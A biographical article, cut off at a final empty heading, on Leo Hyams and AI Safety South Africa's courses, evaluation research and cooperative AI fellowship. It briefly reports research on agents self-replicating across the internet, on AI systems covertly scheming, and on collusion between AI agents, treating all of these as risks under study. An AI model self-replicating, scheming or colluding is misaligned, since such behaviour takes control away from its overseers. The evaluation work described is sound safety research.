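# Leo Hyams: career and work in AI safety in South Africa

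## Background and the start of AI Safety Cape Town, to mid-2025

Leo Hyams is the founder and executive director of AI Safety South Africa (AISSA), a Cape Town organisation that trains people to work on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. In their profile on Manifund, a website where donors choose which projects to fund, Hyams describes AISSA's focus as "global catastrophic risk from advanced AI" and says they work on partnerships, project management, mentoring and strategy. Hyams is also a machine learning research engineer who takes on contract work and grant-funded research. In April 2026 AISSA finished running a three-month research fellowship for ten people, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*.

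AI safety is research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. Much of it concerns misalignment, which Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) explains as the risk that AI systems pursue goals nobody gave them and harm people in the process. Open Philanthropy is an American grantmaker and one of AISSA's funders. Most of Hyams's work up to mid-2025 was field-building, which brings people, money and institutions into a research field through, for example, courses, fellowships and events. A field-builder may publish little, and the results appear mostly in other people's careers, so it is hard to tell how much any one course or conversation contributed.

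Hyams's profiles on Manifund name no degree, no job before AI Safety Cape Town (AISSA's earlier name) and no route into the field.

### AI safety in Cape Town before the organisation

Interest in AI safety in Cape Town grew partly out of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for the most useful ways to help others. According to the organisers' *Retrospective for Inaugural EA SA Summit 2024*, the movement in South Africa began in 2018 with a student society at the University of Cape Town (UCT). That society, Effective Altruism UCT, organised the country's first workshop on AI safety and governance in 2023. The Centre for Effective Altruism funded the workshop, which was held at IndabaX South Africa, a national machine learning gathering.

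Effective Altruism UCT's *The First South African Workshop on AI Safety and Governance* lists three talks. Jonas Kgomo, founder of the grassroots group Equiano Research Lab, surveyed AI safety work in Africa. Zainab Chirwa, a law student who chaired the UCT society, spoke on AI governance from an African perspective. Benjamin Sturgeon introduced technical research. Sturgeon, a former machine learning engineer, was then an independent researcher in Cape Town, funded by a grant from the Long Term Future Fund. He was trying to measure how much agency AI systems show when they learn by trial and reward. Hyams is not listed as a speaker.

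There were other attempts to start something more lasting. Kgomo and Claude Formanek, a UCT doctoral student also listed on the workshop's page, were on the team of a proposed AI alignment research lab for Africa, which they described on Manifund. The effective altruism community formed a national organisation in February 2024 and held a one-day summit in Cape Town that October, which 52 people attended. The programme included a session of short talks on AI safety and a meetup on the subject, alongside animal welfare, biosecurity and cash transfers. So Cape Town had a small circle of people who knew the arguments about AI safety, and a few who did research, but it was still one topic among several at these events.

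### Founding

AI Safety Cape Town came out of this setting, though no source gives its founding date. The workshop's organisers did not mention the group when they introduced Sturgeon in 2023, so it most likely started after that, although a speaker's biography might leave out a new venture. It existed by November 2024, when the Condor Initiative, which had run AI safety camps for students in Brazil, was raising money on Manifund for a South African camp and named AI Safety Cape Town as its local partner.

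Two people, Sturgeon and Hyams, call themselves co-founders of AI Safety Cape Town. Sturgeon's Manifund profile also mentions a master's degree in progress at UCT, supervised by Jonathan Shock, on the interpretability of reinforcement learning models. In an early profile, Hyams gave their position as "Co-Founder and Head of Operations at AI Safety Cape Town", said they worked from Cape Town and London, and listed a research interest in how strong AI may affect human agency. There is no record of whether anyone else helped found the organisation.

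Hyams did not publish a description of the operations job, so their duties can only be inferred from the group's activities. Hyams wrote the funding request for its first course and replied on the organisation's behalf when a prospective donor asked about it. Sturgeon was technical lead on that course. By then, Hyams and Sturgeon had run several AI safety workshops.

### The pilot course

The course was a pilot of AI Safety Fundamentals, a curriculum from BlueDot Impact, a British nonprofit that teaches people about AI risk. Eighteen volunteers facilitated it and 76 participants completed it. It was AI Safety Cape Town's first course of this kind, although Sturgeon had taken part in AI Safety Fundamentals several times. Hyams reported very good feedback on the facilitators but gave no figures. The number of people who enrolled is also missing, so the completion rate is unknown.

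Afterwards Hyams tried to raise money to pay the volunteers. *Paying our teaching assistants for an AISF course* asked Manifund's donors for $220 for each of the eighteen facilitators, a total of $3,960, or roughly $52 for each person who finished the course. The group had a small field-building grant from Open Philanthropy at the time. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, asked whether an organisation was behind the course, and Hyams named AI Safety Cape Town. No money came in, and Manifund lists the project as not funded.

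None of the donors gave a reason, but the request was unusual because the work was already finished. Under the heading for goals, Hyams wrote that they were completed, and under the heading for possible failure, that the question did not apply. A donor would have been rewarding volunteers for a course that had already happened, and Hyams did not argue that the payment would help keep them for the next one.

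### Condor Camp and the courses of 2025

The partnership with the Condor Initiative gave AI Safety Cape Town a different role, which was to support students after a camp. The camp was a week of lectures, exercises and career workshops for talented students. Its organisers worried that a week might interest students without leading to anything further, so they planned for AI Safety Cape Town to point them to openings and hold them to their plans over the following six to twelve months.

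Twenty-four people attended. Carmen Csilla Medina, who reported on the results for the Condor Initiative, wrote that 8% of them, or two people, went on to work on evaluations for the UK AI Security Institute (the British government body that tests advanced AI systems) through AI Safety Cape Town. Six participants founded university AI safety groups, four at the Witwatersrand and two at Stellenbosch. The numbers are small, but the local group did what the plan intended, at least for two students, by offering paid technical work to people who wanted to go further.

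By June 2025, AI Safety South Africa was recruiting well outside Cape Town. That month it opened applications for three courses, with a deadline of 19 June, and promised applicants an answer by 25 June.

| Course | Length | Start | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment | 12 weeks | 30 June 2025 | Online, Cape Town, Stellenbosch, Johannesburg, Pretoria |
| AI Governance | 12 weeks | 30 June 2025 | Online, Cape Town, Stellenbosch, Johannesburg, Pretoria |
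| Economic Impact of AI | 10 weeks | June 2025 | Online, Cape Town |

Alignment here means the technical problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Governance covers the laws, policies and institutions that might keep AI development safe. The third course turned from catastrophic risk to a subject of local interest, since a workshop at the 2024 summit had already dealt with AI and labour. Applicants could choose more than one course, and the organisers suggested spending about an hour on the form.

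The application form shows what the organisation planned, while a later, vaguer figure describes actual participation. In a proposal posted on Manifund before October 2025 to raise money for the research fellowship, Hyams credited Imaan Khadir, who ran operations at AISSA and directed Effective Altruism South Africa, with leading core operations for two AI Safety Fundamentals courses of more than 100 participants each. Hyams gave no dates for the courses. They could be the alignment and governance courses of June 2025, or one could be the pilot, if more than 100 people started it and 76 finished. The difference between 76 and "100+" is therefore not good evidence of growth. The expansion from one city to four is better supported, at least as a plan.

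### Careers

In the same proposal, Hyams said that they had helped at least ten people make major career decisions to move into AI safety. Hyams's examples were a software engineer at BlueDot Impact, a fellow of MATS (a well-known AI safety research training programme), and people with safety papers at AAAI and NeurIPS, two of the main academic AI conferences.

Those are respectable places to work, and ten would be a good number for a small group far from the field's centres in California and London. But the claim appears in an appeal for money, Hyams named none of the ten, and "supported" could mean anything from a year of mentoring to one useful conversation. Hyams also gave no estimate of how many would have made the move anyway, which is what a funder would most want to know. The Condor Initiative had at least tried to find this out. After its most recent camp in Brazil, it asked participants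 how likely they were to have got similar results without it, and 82% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely". Such answers tend to overstate a programme's effect, because people who have just enjoyed a camp are poor judges of what they would have done without it.

There is one account from someone Hyams and Sturgeon influenced, though it dates from 2026 and so falls outside the ten. Brendon Chikavanga, a software engineer in Cape Town, is switching to full-time safety research. He credits the move partly to a talk in which Hyams brought home how few people work on the problem, and partly to a conversation with Sturgeon. Chikavanga had worried about AI risk since 2018, read about it alone for a couple of years and taken a BlueDot course, and is now an intern at AISSA. Hyams and Sturgeon seem to have helped him act on a concern he already had.

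### A new name and a new title

The form for the June 2025 courses is the earliest dated use of the name AI Safety South Africa. Medina's report on the camp, written some time after November 2024, still uses "AIS Capetown". The name therefore probably changed between the end of 2024 and June 2025, but partners often keep using an old name for a while, so only the June 2025 date is secure. The new name had appeared in the press by 19 September 2025, when TimesLIVE's *Innovate Africa* ran an interview with Hyams for a general South African audience.

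No one has published a reason for the change, but it fits the wider reach of the 2025 courses. AI Safety South Africa states on its donation page that its purpose is to develop talent across Southern Africa to prepare for AI risk. The page also lists Ashgro Inc as the organisation's host. Ashgro is its fiscal sponsor, meaning a registered charity that receives and administers money for a project, so that a small group can accept donations without first setting up its own charity.

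Hyams's title also changed, from co-founder and head of operations in the early profile to "Founder & Executive Director" in the 2025 fellowship proposal and their current Manifund profile. The proposal lists Sturgeon, who was technical lead on the pilot course, as strategic director and a member of the fellowship's advisory committee. Sturgeon's profile still uses the word "co-founded". No source explains how the two divided the work before or after these changes, or why Hyams's title changed from "co-founder" to "founder".

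### Research on human agency

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) thanks Hyams and Ethan Vorster for early contributions to the design of the system and to the literature review, but does not list Hyams as an author. This is very likely the project Hyams had in mind in the early profile, because its subject closely matches the research interest described there, and Sturgeon and Daniel Samuelson both list AI Safety Cape Town among their affiliations. There is no sign of a separate publication by Hyams on human agency.

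The paper defines human agency as a person's capacity to shape their future deliberately by acting in their environment. Sturgeon and colleagues worry that people who hand more and more decisions to AI may gradually lose control of their lives. To measure how well chatbots support agency, they chose six behaviors: asking clarifying questions, avoiding manipulation of the user's values, correcting misinformation, leaving important decisions to the user, encouraging learning and maintaining social boundaries.

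They built the tests largely with AI. For each behaviour, a language model wrote 3,000 candidate messages from imaginary users, and a second pass scored their quality and kept the best 2,000. The researchers then sorted these into 500 clusters of similar messages and took the most central message from each, which gave 3,000 tests across the six behaviours. Another model graded the chatbots' replies. Each reply started with ten points and lost some for every listed fault. In one test, a statistics student asks for help understanding why a measure of fit keeps falling as they add variables to a regression, and asks not to be told the answer outright. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from the AI company Anthropic, suggested a small experiment and scored ten. The older Claude 3 Haiku explained the answer directly and scored zero.

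Average scores across 25 models ranged from 24% for asking clarifying questions to 42% for avoiding value manipulation. Anthropic's models gave the most support overall but came last on avoiding value manipulation. In that test, an imaginary user has an odd preference, such as a love of palindromes, which the model should respect even if doing so costs money. Newer models were not reliably better. On maintaining social boundaries, which means declining to become a user's partner or financial adviser, the Claude 3.5 models scored between 89% and 94%, while the Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%.

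To check the grading model, the team had 468 people assess 900 of the replies and compared the results on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The model agreed with the average human score at 0.58, while individual people agreed with the average of the others at only 0.32. This supports using the model as a grader, but it also suggests that people have different ideas of what supporting agency looks like. A user who wants an AI companion, for instance, could fairly object that a refusal takes a choice away from them. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that such objections have merit and ask developers not to treat the scores as a target. The tests are also only in English and cover only a single exchange, whereas dependence on a chatbot would presumably build up over months.

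Hyams helped early on with the design and the reading, but it is unclear from the acknowledgment which features of the finished benchmark came from their contribution. The acknowledgment does show that they worked on evaluations, which test what an AI system can do or tends to do, before leading their own studies of AI agents in 2025.

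## Research on testing AI agents, 2025

The human agency benchmark that Hyams had helped with measured what chatbots tend to do in a single reply. In 2025 Hyams worked on evaluations, or "evals", for AI agents. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes agents in *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* as systems that can make longer-term plans, work semi-autonomously and use tools such as web browsers and databases. It tests agents because a system that can act on its own in the world can also do more harm.

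Many of the dangerous things an agent might do are long-horizon tasks, which require many steps that depend on one another. For instance, an agent trying to copy itself across the internet would have to get access to another machine, move its files there and start the copy, and an early mistake could ruin every later step. Tests made of such tasks are the most realistic, but they cost a lot.

Building tests for AI agents takes skilled labour. AISI expected to pay outside developers £100 to £200 per hour of development and £3,000 to £15,000 for a successful task, which implies roughly 15 to 150 hours of work on each. Running the tests is also expensive, because an agent may need hundreds of steps for one attempt and each step requires another call to the model. In an extreme case, it cost $22,000 to run the Darwin-Gödel Machine, a coding agent that modifies itself, once on a well-known set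 of bug-fixing tasks.

Comparing agents with people adds a further expense because people have to do the tasks. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed people with relevant expertise before comparing AI models with them. According to a review of the paper, the 170 tasks took from a couple of seconds to eight hours, and participants earned extra for speed or success. Some gave up, submitted wrong answers or ran out of time. Only successful attempts counted towards a task's length, so the researchers needed more hours of human work than the final figures reflect.

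### The AISI bounties

AISI's programme for buying tests was open by early November 2024, when it still called itself the AI Safety Institute. It offered bounties for finished work that met its criteria in two categories. One was evaluations of how well agents work independently on risky tasks, such as self-replication across the internet, the example AISI gave. The other was scaffolding, the tools, prompts and error handling that developers put around a model so it can act as an agent. AISI wanted good scaffolding because poor scaffolding could make a model look less capable in tests than it is.

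Applicants first submitted a design. AISI moved the deadline from 30 November to 14 December 2024 because interest was higher than expected. Successful applicants who proposed an evaluation received £2,000 for computing costs and built the test with feedback from AISI. Finished work was due by 15 March 2025. AISI accepted tests of dangerous actions and tests of the basic skills an AI system would need before it could take them. Hyams's later research took the second approach.

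In the 2025 fellowship proposal on Manifund, Hyams wrote that they had led a team of four that completed four bounties. According to the timetable, the team did this work between late 2024 and mid-March 2025. Hyams did not name the tests or the other team members, or say how much the team was paid. If all four bounties were for evaluations, the total would have been between £12,000 and £60,000 at AISI's indicative prices. The content of the work is known only from the programme's general description, in which evaluations measure how well an agent works independently and scaffolds help it do so.

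AISI has since reported that success rates on its self-replication evaluations rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. There is no stated link between those evaluations and the ones from Hyams's team. The rise shows why an institute would want a steady supply of new tests, because a test that nearly every model fails one year may be so easy a few years later that it no longer distinguishes between models.

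Jaco Du Toit, a machine learning engineer from Cape Town who became one of Hyams's co-authors, also took part in the bounty programme. He attended Condor Camp in November 2024 and worked on agent evaluations with the AI Safety Engineering Taskforce from January to March 2025. The taskforce is probably the group called ASET in Manifund's *Inspect Evals*, which is part of Arcadia Impact and maintains a shared library of AI tests. Du Toit may have been one of the two camp participants whom the Condor Initiative counted as going on to AISI work, and he may have been on Hyams's team.

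### Predicting long tasks from short ones

In March 2025, Hyams, Du Toit and Samuel Brown began a project on the precursors to dangerous capabilities in AI agents. They wrote the resulting paper with Daniil Anisimov and presented it at a NeurIPS 2025 workshop. The conference page lists the authors in the order Brown, Du Toit, Hyams, Anisimov. Hyams's 2025 proposal gives their role as "Lead author".

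In *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Brown, Du Toit and colleagues started from the problem that a long task draws on many skills at once. If an agent fails, the result does not show which skill it lacked, and if it nearly succeeds, it is hard to predict how soon a better model will complete the task. The team hypothesised that a few general abilities come first and make robust autonomy possible, including persistence (keeping at a task), dexterity (handling tools well) and adaptability (changing approach when circumstances change). For example, an agent that keeps repeating a failed command will do badly at almost any long task.

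They then wrote proxy evaluations, which are short, cheap tests used to predict results on longer, more expensive ones. A program generated the problems from a template, so new ones cost almost nothing to produce. This also reduces a known weakness of fixed tests, that a model may have seen the answers in its training data.

The best predictor was a simple test of adaptability based on developmental psychology. A familiar example from that field, though not necessarily the one the team adapted, is a card-sorting game for young children. The child sorts cards by colour, and then the experimenter asks for the same cards sorted by shape. Many three-year-olds keep sorting by colour, even when they can repeat the new rule. A version for AI agents could change the rule partway through and count how many moves an agent needs to adjust. The program could generate as many games as the researchers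 wanted by varying the objects, the rules and when the rule changes.

Brown and colleagues chose SWE-bench as the longer test to predict. *Training Versatile Coding Agents in Synthetic Environments* (2025) calls it the standard benchmark for bug fixing in popular Python projects. An agent receives a report of a real software problem and has to change the code to solve it. The grading is automatic. In the widely used version, SWE-bench Verified, a solution counts if it passes tests that human programmers wrote for the original repair, according to *Research Update* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

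Scores on the adaptability test correlated with SWE-bench scores at r = 0.95, and scores on three other proxies correlated with them at more than 0.8. One proxy that takes only about ten steps also correlated strongly with many other evaluations, which take hundreds. Brown and colleagues do not say whether this was the adaptability test. If the relationship holds, a researcher could roughly estimate a new model's abilities for a small fraction of the usual cost.

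### What the correlations can support

The letter r is the usual symbol for the correlation coefficient, which measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. If each model i has a proxy score x and a SWE-bench score y, and a bar marks the average, then

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

An r of 1 means that the points lie exactly on a rising line, and 0 means that they show no linear trend. The square of r is the share of the variation in one score that a linear fit to the other explains. At 0.95, that share is about 90%, and the typical error in predicting SWE-bench scores is about 31% of their original spread. At 0.8, the share falls to 64% and the typical error rises to 60% of the spread, so the three weaker proxies are much less useful than the single figure might suggest.

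The reliability of the 0.95 correlation depends on how many models the team tested, which they don't report in their abstract. With five models, the standard 95% confidence interval around r = 0.95 would run from about 0.42 to almost 1, and with twenty, from about 0.88 to 0.98. The team also tried several proxies, and the best of several will tend to look somewhat better than it really is. They call the results preliminary and propose testing more models on more of these artificial tasks.

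The same caution applies to their predictive model, which used the proxy scores to estimate how agents would do on SWE-bench. The true scores fell within the model's error bars, but the error bars were large. If such a model predicted that an agent would solve 50% of the problems, give or take 30 percentage points, true scores of 25% and 75% would both fit the prediction, though they describe very different agents. Someone deciding whether a system has crossed a danger threshold needs a much narrower range.

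The correlation may also reflect general ability rather than adaptability. Newer and larger models tend to be better at nearly everything, so scores on most sensible tests will rise together in a sample that runs from weak models to strong ones. *PACE* (2026), a later attempt to predict results on costly agent tests, uses this pattern. It notes that SWE-bench requires planning, writing code and checking it, all of which cheaper question-and-answer tests already measure, and proposes a careful selection of those existing questions as the proxy. If such questions can also predict SWE-bench scores, a high correlation does not single out adaptability as the cause of success on long tasks. A more telling test would compare models of similar general ability to see whether the more adaptable ones still did better.

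The ten-step result suggests the same thing. A test that short can hardly measure persistence over hundreds of steps. It may predict well because some basic skill matters more than endurance, or simply because it picks up general ability. Which explanation is right may not matter much to someone who only wants a quick forecast, at least while new models resemble the old ones. It matters more for the claim about precursors, and for predicting how a new kind of model that is strong in some respects and weak in others will perform.

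Apollo Research, an AI evaluation organisation, had less success with precursor tests. Its *Research note* reports that its precursor tests for scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals of its own, had limited power to predict results on its tests of scheming. Apollo judged them clearly too unreliable for high-stakes decisions and recommended testing the ability of interest directly wherever possible. This does not refute Brown and colleagues, because Apollo's set of tests was also small and scheming differs from fixing software. But fixing software is also quite different from the dangerous tasks that motivated Brown and colleagues' project, and Apollo's result is a reason not to assume that a proxy that works for one kind of task will work for another.

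SWE-bench has its own limits as a target. In METR's study of 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, AI agents from early 2025 often wrote code that worked but was hard to use without changes because of poor formatting, missing tests or low general quality. Even a proxy that predicted SWE-bench scores perfectly could still overstate how well agents do the job. The benchmark was also becoming easy. In *Live-SWE-agent* (November 2025), an agent solved 77.4% of SWE-bench Verified, more than any other on the benchmark's leaderboard at the time. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* describes how harder software tests were replacing the SWE-bench family by 2026, so anyone using the method now would have to refit it to a newer test.

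This turnover also supports the approach, because expensive tests go out of date quickly and finding a few durable abilities that predict performance across many of them would save a lot of work. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations* describes a related, larger effort to rate every task by how much it demands of a small set of abilities, drawn partly from psychology and research on animal cognition, and to compare those demands with what a model can do. The idea behind the Cape Town project was reasonable, and other researchers were pursuing a similar one. The project's evidence was enough to justify a larger study, but not yet to rely on the proxies.

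### The Challenge Fund award

In the 2025 proposal, Hyams wrote that AISSA had recently won $134,000 from AISI's Challenge Fund for research on the science of evals. Apollo Research had argued for such a science in *We need a science of evals*, with the aim of turning exploratory testing into methods rigorous enough to serve as a basis for industry norms and laws. One question for this science is whether a cheap test predicts the result of an expensive one. The proposal gives only the general subject of the research, so the grant may or may not have continued the work on proxies.

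The fund opened on 5 March 2025. According to UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute launches Challenge Fund*, it had £5 million in total and offered £50,000 to £200,000 per project to universities and nonprofits in Britain and abroad. AISSA's award was worth roughly £100,000 at the exchange rate of the time. AISI received over a hundred applications in the first three months. The British government's Contracts Finder (2025) lists the closing date as 1 August 2025. Hyams's proposal dates from before October, so the decision must have come between spring and early autumn.

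Applicants had to show that the research would not happen without the money. According to AISI's *Grants*, they first submitted an expression of interest, and shortlisted applicants then worked on a full application with a sponsor from AISI's research staff. The award is better evidence of outside confidence in Hyams's research than the workshop paper alone, because specialists in testing AI systems examined the plan before AISI funded it.

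AISI originally planned to pay only when a project ended. After applicants complained about the terms, it switched to paying monthly in arrears, subject to progress reports. This helps small organisations, although they still have to cover each month's costs until the money arrives. AISI allows one advance payment in exceptional cases.

Neither AISI nor Hyams appears to have published findings from the grant in 2026. The progress reports go to AISI, so there may be unpublished results.

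## Directing AI Safety South Africa, from late 2025 to the present

Hyams was preparing a three-month research fellowship in Cape Town while the Challenge Fund grant supported research on evaluations. The fellowship was to be much more intensive than AISSA's part-time courses. The organisation also had $117,000 from Open Philanthropy for general support, slightly less than the planned cost of hosting six fellows. While raising money for the fellowship, Hyams gave their fullest public account of why AI safety work should happen in South Africa.

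### The case for Cape Town

Kieno Kammies, the founder of Innovate Africa, interviewed Hyams in September 2025. TimesLIVE wrote in its introduction to the video that AISSA wants African businesses, regulators and communities to have a say before others make decisions that affect them. The article does not quote Hyams. Hyams's argument in the fellowship proposal on Manifund was mostly about where researchers can afford to live and are allowed to work.

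Hyams described Cape Town as a cheaper base than the research hubs of Britain and the United States, with a high quality of life. In Hyams's view, the city would give African researchers a way into the field and be an option for people from elsewhere who face restrictive visa rules. Hyams also saw growing demand for AI safety researchers at the universities of Cape Town, the Witwatersrand and Stellenbosch.

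The cost argument is plausible, but Hyams gave no figures for London or California to compare with. Rent and office space probably cost less in Cape Town, but stipends may not if the programme competes for the same people. The visa argument depends on how easily South Africa admits researchers, which Hyams did not discuss.

Hyams also hoped the fellowship would help shape an African research agenda, partly by informing the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security, a new research lab at UCT. Jonathan Shock, who co-leads the hub, had a somewhat different emphasis from Hyams, whose profile puts global catastrophic risk first. At the hub's launch, according to UCT News' *UCT leads global conversation on AI safety*, Shock said that much of the world's AI safety work had focused on existential risks, and drew attention to neglected problems with AI in African settings. A fellowship in Cape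 Town on how AI agents behave towards one another could bring researchers to the city without doing much about the problems Shock raised.

In about August 2026, Hyams gave $25 to a technical training initiative run by a group called BASE and described AI safety in a comment as "highly consequential but highly demographically concentrated". They did not say which groups were missing or how their absence affects the research.

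### Cooperative AI

The fellowship was on cooperative AI, the study of how AI systems and people can cooperate and what goes wrong when many AI agents interact. The evaluations Hyams had worked on in 2025 tested one agent at a time. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* that agents that do well alone may still do badly together, and that agents increasingly interact in consumer markets, automated bidding and finance.

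The standard illustration is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose two agents earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while an agent that defects against a cooperator earns 5 and leaves the other with 0. Defecting earns more whatever the other agent does, so two self-interested agents both defect and get 1 each, though they would have got 3 each by cooperating.

Cooperation between AI systems can also be dangerous. The University of Cape Town's call for fellowship applications, *Shape the future of AI safety and human cooperation* (2025), listed multi-agent safety as its first research area, with the aim of preventing collusion between AI systems. The second was gradual disempowerment, the possibility that people lose control little by little as AI takes over more decisions, which was close to Hyams's earlier interest in human agency. The third was the use of AI to help people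 cooperate.

Before the Cape Town fellowship, PIBBSS, a research initiative that studies parallels between intelligent behaviour in natural and artificial systems, had opened a cooperative AI track for up to six people within its 2025 fellowship. The Cooperative AI Foundation supported the track, and both organisations became partners in the Cape Town programme.

### The plan and its budget

UCT advertised twelve places on 9 September 2025 and invited applicants ranging from outstanding undergraduates to professors changing field. More than 1,000 people had applied by the time Hyams posted the proposal, before the final deadline of 1 October. AISSA could pay for only six fellows, and Hyams wanted twelve to fifteen. Hyams called the shortfall the programme's most urgent risk, because fellows learn from one another and a small group would make a poor network.

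Each fellow would cost about $20,500. Hyams gave the budget as percentages, which correspond to these amounts:

| Item | Share | Per fellow |
|---|---|---|
| Stipend | 46% | $9,430 |
| Accommodation | 10% | $2,050 |
| Research managers | 9% | $1,845 |
| Fiscal sponsorship | 8% | $1,640 |
| Buffer | 6% | $1,230 |
| Travel | 5% | $1,025 |
| Meals | 4% | $820 |
| Other operating costs | 4% | $820 |
| Retreat | 3% | $615 |
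| Computing | 2% | $410 |
| Office space | 2% | $410 |
| Memorabilia | 1% | $205 |

The stipend comes to about $3,140 a month over three months, close to the $3,000 that UCT advertised. The fee to the fiscal sponsor, which handles AISSA's money, was almost as much as the cost of the research managers who would guide the fellows' work.

When Hyams wrote the proposal, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had given $30,000 and the Cooperative AI Foundation had pledged $100,000. The pledge depended on AISSA finding another $35,000, though Hyams expected the foundation to drop that condition. Together these would cover six fellows at the planned cost, with about $7,000 left over. Twelve fellows would have cost $246,000 and fifteen $307,500.

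The Manifund appeal did little to close the funding gap. Hyams's account shows three donations to the fellowship, of $2,500, $20 and $10, which together come to about an eighth of the cost of one fellow. The programme still grew to ten people, which would cost $205,000 at the planned rate. The Survival and Flourishing Fund later contributed, though Hyams had not listed it among the funders in the proposal, and its grant probably paid for much of the increase. Neither the size of that grant nor the programme's final cost is public.

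### The fellowship, January to April 2026

AISSA ran the programme. The Cooperative AI Foundation provided funding and oversaw the research, and the mentors came through its network. PIBBSS, by then also known as Principles of Intelligence, contributed its method for running fellowships and helped with operations. UCT's AI Initiative, which Shock directs, was to provide research positions and institutional infrastructure. Lambda, a cloud computing company, supplied processors for the experiments.

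Hyams had a small team. Imaan Khadir worked on operations, and Tegan Green, who had managed projects in the film industry, organised events. Claude Formanek, the UCT doctoral student who had earlier proposed an African alignment lab, managed the fellows' research. Charl Botha also worked for AISSA as a specialist.

About one in a hundred applicants got a place. The ten fellows came from South Africa, Sudan, China, India, Brazil, Singapore, the United States and Switzerland. If each fellow is counted under one country, two to four came from Africa and the rest from other continents. This fits Hyams's plan for an international group with some African members. AISSA has not reported whether visa rules had kept any of the fellows out of programmes elsewhere.

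The foundation names eight mentors, including Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind, Vincent Conitzer of Carnegie Mellon University, Michiel Bakker of MIT and Zhijing Jin of the University of Toronto. After an opening retreat, the fellows worked on their own projects with a mentor and a research manager.

On 27 March, AISSA and Stellenbosch University's Policy Innovation Lab held a workshop where fellows presented unfinished work. Stellenbosch researchers spoke about adapting AI models to African contexts and about making the moral assumptions in AI training explicit. Hyams is not among the eight speakers named in the lab's report.

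The fellowship closed in April with talks and a poster session at UCT, which Hyams introduced. More than 80 guests attended. The Cape Town software engineer who credits Hyams and Sturgeon with his move into safety research heard Hyams speak there. He says Sturgeon had already persuaded him to help now rather than later, and Hyams's talk made him decide to do it within the year. He was already close to making the move, and we can't tell from his account alone how many other guests changed their plans.

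Hyams said afterwards that the fellowship had proved "we run world-class programmes from Cape Town". Hyams also expected people to look back on it as a seminal moment for AI safety in the city. The mentors who took part and the number of applicants give the first claim some support. It is too early to judge the second, which depends on what the fellows do next and whether researchers keep coming.

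### What the fellows produced

By November 2026 at least four of the ten fellows had written papers from their projects. Akash Kundu's paper is about the Prisoner's Dilemma. One of Kundu's co-authors is Samuel F. Brown, very probably the Samuel Brown who had worked with Hyams on proxy evaluations.

Kundu and colleagues asked whether AI models cooperate more when they learn that the other player resembles them. The question comes from a dispute in decision theory. If two players nearly always choose alike, one player's cooperating is evidence that the other will too. Under evidential decision theory this is a reason to cooperate, but under causal decision theory it is not, because neither player's choice causes the other's.

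The team told nine models how similar they were to the other player, using levels from 0% to 100%, and had each model choose ten times at each level. With no mention of similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. Six models went from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating at 100%, with most of the change coming before 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of its choices at 80% similarity but stopped cooperating at higher levels. Ten choices per level is a small sample, so the exact percentages are rough, but the difference between always and never cooperating is clear enough.

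The paper also has a formal account of this reasoning. Let both players follow a strategy s, and let b be the chance that the other player copies a switch to some other strategy s′. Then s is stable if, for every s′,

u(s, s) ≥ u(s′, b·s′ + (1 − b)·s)

where u is a player's expected payoff. With the payoffs given earlier, mutual cooperation earns 3, and switching to defection earns 1 × b + 5 × (1 − b), or 5 − 4b. Outright defection therefore stops being profitable once b reaches one half. If players can also defect only part of the time, b has to reach two thirds. When b is 0 the definition gives the ordinary Nash equilibrium, in which nobody gains by changing strategy alone, and when b is 1 it gives the strategy that is best for everyone if all follow it.

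Practical use would need a trustworthy measure of similarity, but the models cooperated about as much whichever test the team used to calculate the score. Gemini and Claude responded even to random scores. An agent that cooperates because of a meaningless score would be easy to exploit, since a dishonest opponent could claim to be similar.

Joseph Low and Oscar Duys worked on cooperation between people. They built Habermolt, a public website where AI agents take part in group discussions on their users' behalf. They described it in *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026), written with Formanek, Bakker and Lewis Hammond of the Cooperative AI Foundation. An agent interviews its user and keeps notes on their views. It can then join discussions on its own, write an opinion for the user and propose a statement for the group to agree on. All the agents rank the proposals, and a voting rule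 determines the winner. Users can correct anything their agent has written.

The site had hosted 140 discussions among 159 agents by the time of the paper. Agents working from their notes tended to write more similar opinions than agents that had first interviewed the user on the topic (0.745 versus 0.649 on a measure of text similarity). In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written without the user present began with the same few words. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, so the comparison is tentative, but it suggests that the agents were often expressing the language model's usual view rather than the user's.

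Users rarely noticed or minded. Of the 91 people whose agents had submitted an opinion through the site's own system, eight had ever revised one. The others may have been satisfied, but Low and Duys suggest in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* that people do not check what an agent has said for them when nothing depends on the result. If so, the figure is low partly because the idea was tested on discussions without consequences. A tenants' committee or a town council might see more corrections, but the errors nobody caught would also do more harm there.

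*HABERMOLT* is on the 2026 programme of ICML, one of the main machine learning conferences. In July 2026 Low and Duys described themselves as co-founders of Habermolt and senior software engineers at Change.org, the petition website. They had kept the project going after the fellowship, although neither mentioned a full-time job in AI safety.

Omer Ebead studied when an AI agent should give out private information. Ebead, Formanek and Leibo (2026), in *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity*, had one AI-played character try to get a detail such as a bank account number from another. In their baseline test, the character holding the detail always gave it to someone who needed it and was entitled to it, and always refused when neither condition held. It made more mistakes when the need was real but the wrong person asked, as often happens in confidence tricks. In one example, a fellow student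 requested bank details that the billing office needed for a refund.

### A new name and the present role

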